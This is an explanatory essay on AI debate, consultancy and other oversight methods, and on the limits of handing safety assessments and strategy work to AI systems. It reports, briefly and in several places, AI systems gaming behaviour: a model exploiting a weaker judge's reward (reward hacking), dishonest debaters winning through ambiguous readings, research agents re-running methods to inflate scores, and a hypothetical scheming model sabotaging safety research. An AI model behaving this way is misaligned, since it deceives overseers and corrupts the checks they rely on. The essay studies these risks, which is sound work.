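In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which answer is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that telling the truth is the best way to win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy. A board that reads only memo B is also in a similar position.

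In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive, much as the board earlier chose among sixteen memos. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

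| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Selecting consultants more strongly for persuasiveness made AI judges less accurate, but selecting debaters the same way made the judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Competition for approval can therefore favour correctness when each advocate faces an equally capable opponent.

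This result depended on the quotations. AI judges did worse when they saw only arguments, and better with quotations alone than with both. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Debate may have helped largely because it gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, only some of which hid information from the judge. Debate generally beat consultancy. When judges could not see the relevant article, they also usually did better with debate than without help, but every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and science questions, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Of the two judges that were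 weaker than the debaters but still reasonably capable, one did better with debate and the other showed no clear difference.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. It usually chose correctly, but judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones, so their approval was almost no help in telling whether an answer was correct. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones.

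Earlier experiments with people had found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave readers one human-written argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Readers had up to five minutes with the story and could see selected excerpts. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with both rounds. The difference was not significant. The arguments had less to add because these readers could look at the story themselves.

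### Questions on which people already disagree

Directors usually already have opinions, so experiments on contested questions are closer to their situation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people, half of whom doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both sceptics and other participants.

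Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard a single advocate. Lower scores are better, and someone who always stated 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than people did after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the 507 participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. (Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.)

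The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because each question had only two options and people who abandoned their first answer and guessed would have risen to 50% anyway. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people and the consultancy group only 80, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. A board therefore can't assume that debate will make an AI judge more accurate.

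Debate might matter more in training, where a model has many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The researchers also slowed the debate version's learning to keep it stable, which may partly explain why it took longer to exploit the judge.

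### When no single step settles the matter

In the original theory, a judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it depends on one small step that the judge can check. That works for a proof with one faulty line or a story with one decisive sentence, but a recommendation on whether to release a model may have no such step.

Suppose the board has ten test results, each 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. If the board starts with even odds and the results are independent, the probability that the model is safe is 98%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and count as only one result, it is 60%. If they count as three, it is 77%. Two debaters could agree on every result and still disagree about how much the results overlap, and no quotation would settle it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate may fail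 on safety assessments because existing versions have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

An argument can also be too long or complicated for anyone to locate its flaw, even if the opponent suspects one, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Sometimes the opponent finds the flaw but the judge misses it. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 of their strongest judge's mistakes on logic puzzles and traced 11 to the judge's own errors in logic, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw. In six of another 12 mistakes, on general-knowledge questions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. Directors who ask whether a model is "safe enough" also let both advocates choose the interpretation that suits them.

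### Taking the style out

A board could have someone remove the author's name from every memo and rewrite them all to the same length, with the same headings and the same neutral tone. In the model of sixteen memos, this reduces the weight the board gives to persuasiveness. At a checkability of 0.2, choosing by approval becomes worse than choosing at random when the correlation between persuasiveness and correctness falls below −0.25. Halving the weight on persuasiveness lowers that threshold to −0.5.

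Limiting the length of arguments has the best evidence. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and AI judges favoured the longer arguments. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, critics without a word limit wrote more and more until they won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept critics from making some points clearly or with enough nuance. In the persuasion experiments with human listeners, limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters.

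Giving AI judges only quotations is the most extreme version of this measure, since it removes the author's prose entirely, and the judges did better that way. It worked because a quotation from a story can answer a question about the story, but test results don't answer whether to delay a release, because someone still has to explain what they imply.

Putting both memos in the same format can also discard useful information. Memo A's list of unknowns might shrink to "some uncertainty remains", which would make the two memos look more alike than they are. Confidence is sometimes informative, so the format should include a probability rather than just remove expressions of doubt. The person or model rewriting the memos also decides what counts as style, and may introduce errors that the directors can't see.

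Hiding the adviser's name prevents prestige from winning approval, but it also hides the adviser's record. Losing that record matters little if the adviser has made only a few recommendations that nobody scored, but a lot if the adviser has hundreds of scored forecasts. Hiding that an AI wrote the advice may make little difference, judging by the conflict experiments of Cheng and colleagues.

### Protecting the evaluator's own judgement

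Directors who write down their view and reasons before opening either memo can later see whether a memo changed their minds, and why. They can also compare notes before a memo has swayed them all in the same direction.

Recording an answer before hearing advice does not make people immune to a bad adviser. Everyone in Rahman and colleagues' experiment first recorded an answer and a confidence level. Because everyone did this, the experiment can't show whether it helped. In 140 consultancy sessions, a person who started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of these people still had the right answer at the end. Giving the adviser an opponent clearly helped, at least for people who accepted the scientific consensus. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debate sessions.

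A board can get some of this protection by asking for the case against a recommendation, without staging a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic decided whether to agree or disagree. In three of five model pairings, debate reduced the false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the proposer, with little change in how often judges rejected right answers. One critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

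The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often once it had the critic's opinion. It summarised that opinion instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that they don't know whether the pattern holds for fuzzy tasks.

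It may matter that their critic was free to agree. Suppose half of a model's recommendations are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An objection then raises the probability of a mistake from 50% to 80%. If the board orders the critic to object to everything, the probability stays at 50% after an objection, and the directors have to judge the objection's content, which they already found difficult.

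Contrastive explanations have this weakness. A single model explains both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, and the reader decides. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested them on fact-checking. People who read a one-sided explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong. Reading both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people did not do significantly better than those who used a search engine. A search engine is less useful for advice with no answer to look up, but directors could still spend the time reading the original test results.

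A board can also run the reversal test from sycophancy research. It asks an AI the same question in separate conversations, once as a director who favours release and once as a director who favours delay. The test works only if the AI can't recognise the real user, for example from stored memories.

### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule rewards advisers for stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one example. If an adviser gives an event a probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. For an adviser who believes the true probability is p,

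expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The adviser can't change the first term by stating a different number, and the second is zero only if q equals p. Suppose the adviser believes there is a 55% chance that outside testers will find a serious flaw within 90 days. Stating 55% gives an expected penalty of about 0.25, while stating 95% raises it to about 0.41. A simpler rule, with a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the result, would reward exaggeration. The expected penalty would be 0.495 for stating 55% but only 0.45 for stating 100%.

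As with the stock forecasts, the overconfident adviser would still win most single comparisons, here 55% of them. After 20 independent questions of this kind, the honest adviser would be ahead about 94% of the time. Scoring therefore needs a fair number of questions whose answers everyone can agree on by some date. Whether the board should delay its release is not such a question. A forecast of the probability of a serious failure after release can be scored only if the board releases the model, so an adviser who persuades the board to delay is never scored on it.

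Advisers can still attach forecasts to a recommendation, such as whether a competitor will release first or whether another month of testing will reveal a new fault. Scoring these forecasts would show whether an adviser's confidence deserves trust on related questions, but not whether the adviser weighed them sensibly in making the recommendation. An adviser could also prepare the scored forecasts carefully and the rest of the advice carelessly.

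Similar incentives can make evaluators more cautious. Parrish and colleagues changed their payments so that answering was worthwhile only for readers who were at least 75% sure, instead of 60%. Among readers who had seen both rounds of arguments, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%, because more people abstained. A board can't abstain as easily, because postponing a release decision is the same as following memo A.

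### Ranking the measures for advice without ground truth

The best-supported measure for advice that nobody can score is an opposing advocate who can point to evidence the evaluator can check. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both found that this helped people on questions where many of them held mistaken views, though the Carro result is fragile. Both studies tested factual claims with known answers, and neither tested advice about what to do.

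A single critic who may agree or disagree comes second. This substantially reduced false approval, but the judges were AI systems and the tasks could be scored by a program. Asking the same question with opposite leanings comes third. It is the only measure that can reveal an error on its own without ground truth, but the experiments measured how much AI systems change their answers, not whether people who noticed the changes made better decisions. Length limits come fourth because, although they clearly stop one way of exploiting AI judges, there is less evidence that they improve people's decisions.

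Scoring rules are hard to rank. They would come first for forecasts whose outcomes become known, because the mathematics is well established and forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best in the tournament that Chang, Tetlock and colleagues studied. For a recommendation, they rank below length limits because they can score only its parts. The evidence is weakest for rewriting the tone of the advice, hiding its author, and having evaluators record their own view first. Recording a view takes a director ten minutes, so it may still be worth doing, but rewriting a memo can remove a caveat that should have changed the decision.

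## What follows for giving AI the strategy and governance work of AI safety?

AI systems already do much of the routine work of safety research. At Anthropic they write almost all of the research code and read most of the test transcripts, according to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. Many researchers expect to hand over more, perhaps including the invented board's question of whether a new model is safe enough to release.

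### How a safety assessment could go wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers study the next one. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

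Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if everyone wrongly believes the research has succeeded. They set aside the cases where the plan fails because the first model is already scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe.

Their argument starts from the fuzzy judgements in any such assessment, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large one. People make systematic mistakes in these judgements, so a model that learns from their feedback will make the same mistakes. As with the consultancy behind memo B, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

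These errors could be harder to find than those in human research for several reasons. An AI may make mistakes that no person would, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. It can produce more work than people have time to read carefully, and its arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow. If AI systems also design the measures of progress, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that tries to improve results on it.

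The conclusion is plausible, but much of its support is theoretical. The measurements Bowkis and colleagues cite come mostly from tasks where someone caught the AI's errors, so they can't show how many errors go unnoticed.

### Ten studies and one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. They give no figures, but if the shared assumption still had a 20% chance of being false after all ten results looked reassuring, the chance that all ten studies fail together would be at least 20%. If each study instead rested on its own independent assumption, also with a 20% chance of being false, all ten would fail together only about once in ten million times (0.2¹⁰).

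Suppose also that one valid study would prove the model safe, and that without valid evidence the board would put the chance that it is unsafe at 30%. With the shared assumption, the remaining risk is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Ninety more studies that share the assumption would leave the risk at 6%, but one study that didn't need it, and had its own independent 20% chance of being invalid, would reduce the risk to 1.2%.

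The board can do this arithmetic only if someone has noticed the assumption. Errors can be correlated because AI systems share weights, training data or a reward model, because reviewers share biases, or because studies use the same methods. Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal the problem. Suppose one study is invalid if a first coin lands heads, another if a second coin lands heads, and a third if the two coins match. Any two of these studies are independent, yet all three are invalid 25% of the time, twice as often as three fully independent studies would be.

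The board could ask an AI to select the few most important studies, which would be easier to combine. But then it would have to trust the AI's selection, which is also hard to check.

### How well experts and models judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which safety research proposals experts prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

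The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%, as Baig and colleagues report in their summary.

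Both figures describe unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement reached 68% when the researcher was strongly confident. Those cases were fewer than one in five comparisons, and the reported figures imply agreement of about 44% on the rest. A board that asked two such experts to compare two arbitrary proposals should therefore expect agreement closer to 50% than to 77%.

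In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which was easy to fix. More often, the researchers disagreed about what would work (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and the highest of 19 scores is probably due in part to luck. But its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which suggests some real ability.

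Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A board that has asked the wrong question needs an adviser who will point this out, and a model with this bias is less likely to do so.

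### What agreement with experts can establish

The benchmark's "accuracy" measures agreement with experts, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model that reliably agreed with experts could still be useful, for example by screening hundreds of proposals before a person reads the best ones.

A model's agreement with experts does not show that the experts are right. In the earlier experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts' ratings of AI research proposals were mostly poor predictors of the ratings of the finished papers. Suppose experts choose the better proposal in 70% of pairs. A model that always agrees with them repeats all their mistakes, so it is also right 70% of the time. A model that agrees with them 60% of the time could be right anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time, depending on whether it disagrees mainly with their correct choices or their mistakes.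 So Fable 5's score doesn't prove that it judges research worse than people do. Training a model to raise this score would also be a form of training on approval.

Models seem better at judging arguments than research proposals. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into a score on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on the research proposals, scored highest at 73.6. The estimated practical ceiling is about 91.

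That index also depends heavily on expert opinion. Sixty percent of it measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments about AI risk, philosophy and related subjects match human ratings. Cooper was one of the raters for nearly all of these arguments. Another 20% measures consistency, such as never giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, but a model can be consistent and wrong. The remaining 20% consists of decision theory questions with agreed answers, which models have nearly mastered.

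*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes human ratings that score an argument's correctness separately from its clarity and its strength. Researchers could use these ratings to find out how often clear arguments make claims that an expert considers false.

### One model, two kinds of research

Two studies from 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 very different research to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores from public benchmarks without seeing the test questions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents did not know about.

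The agents' best method beat the best human idea on the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had contributed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it.

Even on these measurable tasks, the checks could miss problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten chosen methods passed, although each lowered scores for following instructions. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

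In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. After several failed attempts to build a detector for a certain kind of change in data, one agent concluded that no such detector could exist. When the researchers repeated that project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had many of the same problems.

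The agents also received AI reviews, which raised many of the authors' objections but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that review too much weight.

The papers were badly written and the reviewers clearly rejected them, so persuasive research did not displace correct research here. In the logs, the agents also dropped more marketable claims and honestly reported negative results. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and a board can rarely find anyone that well prepared to judge a strategy memo.

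Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Because both studies used the same model, the contrast suggests that AI does better research when it has a reliable score to improve. But the contrast can't isolate the effect of checkability, since the open-ended questions were probably also harder.

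### Can measurable research make up for the rest?

Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that progress may not depend on solving hard fuzzy tasks first. He says researchers need an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are, that they can trust to continue the work, and whose output they can still understand. In his view, they don't need to align a superintelligence directly. If the research AI is a weak judge of what is worth studying, they could train it on examples of good judgement, or let it try many ideas, filter the findings and have it replicate the most interesting ones many times. He adds that such judgement takes only a small fraction of researchers' time.

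The results of Chen, Wen and Kirchner support Leike's view that trial and error can replace some judgement when it takes few resources. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. A researcher may choose an assumption in a minute and spend a year on experiments that depend on it.

A commenter on Leike's article says that science corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research, many studies could share an error, with no independent group to catch it. Replicating a result with the same model would remove random errors but not shared ones. The commenter adds that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout, including what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can check them separately.

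This is a strong objection to relying on replication, though human researchers share assumptions too. A developer could use models from different companies, but that may help only partly, since models from three different families missed many wrong answers in the judging experiment described earlier.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether it improves a number. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and predictions help settle disagreements. Conceptual research, which includes overall strategies and much of the work on safety cases (arguments that a system is safe), can be evaluated only by thinking and arguing about it.

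Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and suggests using them to improve the third. Automated researchers could run many experiments on methods for checking AI work, study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, and look inside models for signs of deception. People could then judge conceptual work partly by what they know about the AI that produced it, much as they trust a colleague they know is trying to get things right. He also expects companies to invest in better evaluation, because they want AI to do other hard-to-judge work, such as business strategy.

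Bowkis and colleagues agree that such experiments are worthwhile, but point out that if nobody can judge performance on the hard task, nobody can directly measure whether training or trust carried over to it. They suggest testing methods on people who are not experts in a subject, using questions that experts can answer. The experts' answers would provide something close to ground truth, but someone would still have to judge whether the results apply to questions that experts can't answer. Carlsmith accepts that combining different kinds of evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual, and that evaluation may improve too late if AI advances quickly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far and how soon success on checkable work will carry over to work that is hard to check.

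### A well-meaning adviser with mistaken ethics

An AI that sincerely tries to help could still persuade people of a mistaken view about what a good future is. If a developer trained a model on philosophers' ratings of its moral arguments, the model would learn what convinces philosophers, who have no established answers to check their ratings against. A strategy built on a mistaken view could achieve its goals and still be a disaster. Honesty would not prevent this, because the model could believe everything it said.

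One possible remedy is to penalise a model during training whenever it wins approval for an answer that is provably wrong. The developer would hope that this made the model worse at defending mistakes in general, including in ethics. But because of the gap Bowkis and colleagues describe, the model might learn to avoid only the kinds of mistake that someone can prove.

Governments already rely on human advisers who exaggerate the importance of their field or share its biases, and democracies have survived. This is a good reason not to assume that a persuasive AI would control whoever consults it. The comparison is weaker if officials can no longer follow the reasoning, or if they all consult the same AI. Suppose ten ministries each have an independent adviser who is wrong 20% of the time. On average, two get bad advice, and disagreement among the ten might reveal it. If all ten use one AI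 that is also wrong 20% of the time, the average is still two, but they all get the same good or bad advice, so comparing it wouldn't reveal an error.

### The most exposed tasks

A task is more exposed to persuasive but mistaken advice when people can check little of the advice, when they may not get a chance to correct an error, and when many parts of it depend on the same assumption. The order below follows from these criteria, and no one has tested it experimentally.

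| Task | What people can check | What remains a judgement | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an advanced model is safe to deploy | Individual test results | Whether tests resemble real use, and which results could fail together | Very high |
| Choosing a long-term strategy for AI | Some facts and short-term forecasts | What to aim for, how rivals will react, what another strategy would have achieved | Very high |
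| Setting research priorities | Results of the projects chosen | What the rejected projects would have found | High |
| Designing regulation | Legal consistency, experience with similar rules | How companies will respond, which risks deserve a cost | High |
| Forecasting dated events | Outcomes, over many questions | Which events to ask about | Moderate |
| Reducing a measured fault in a model | Scores on hidden tests | Whether the tests measure the right thing | Lower |

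Persuasive but wrong advice is most worrying in deployment decisions and long-term strategy, because an error could be irreversible. The people who commission this advice may also already have strong opinions and a financial or political interest in one answer. Regulation is less worrying because a government can often amend a rule that works badly, and can sometimes test a rule in one place first.

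AI can still help with the most exposed tasks by producing work that people can check piece by piece. For example, before asking for an overall verdict on a release, the board could ask several models to list the assumptions behind each of the ten studies, and have a specialist check the lists against the studies. If the specialist found the shared assumption, the directors would know that an eleventh study of the same kind was not worth paying for.
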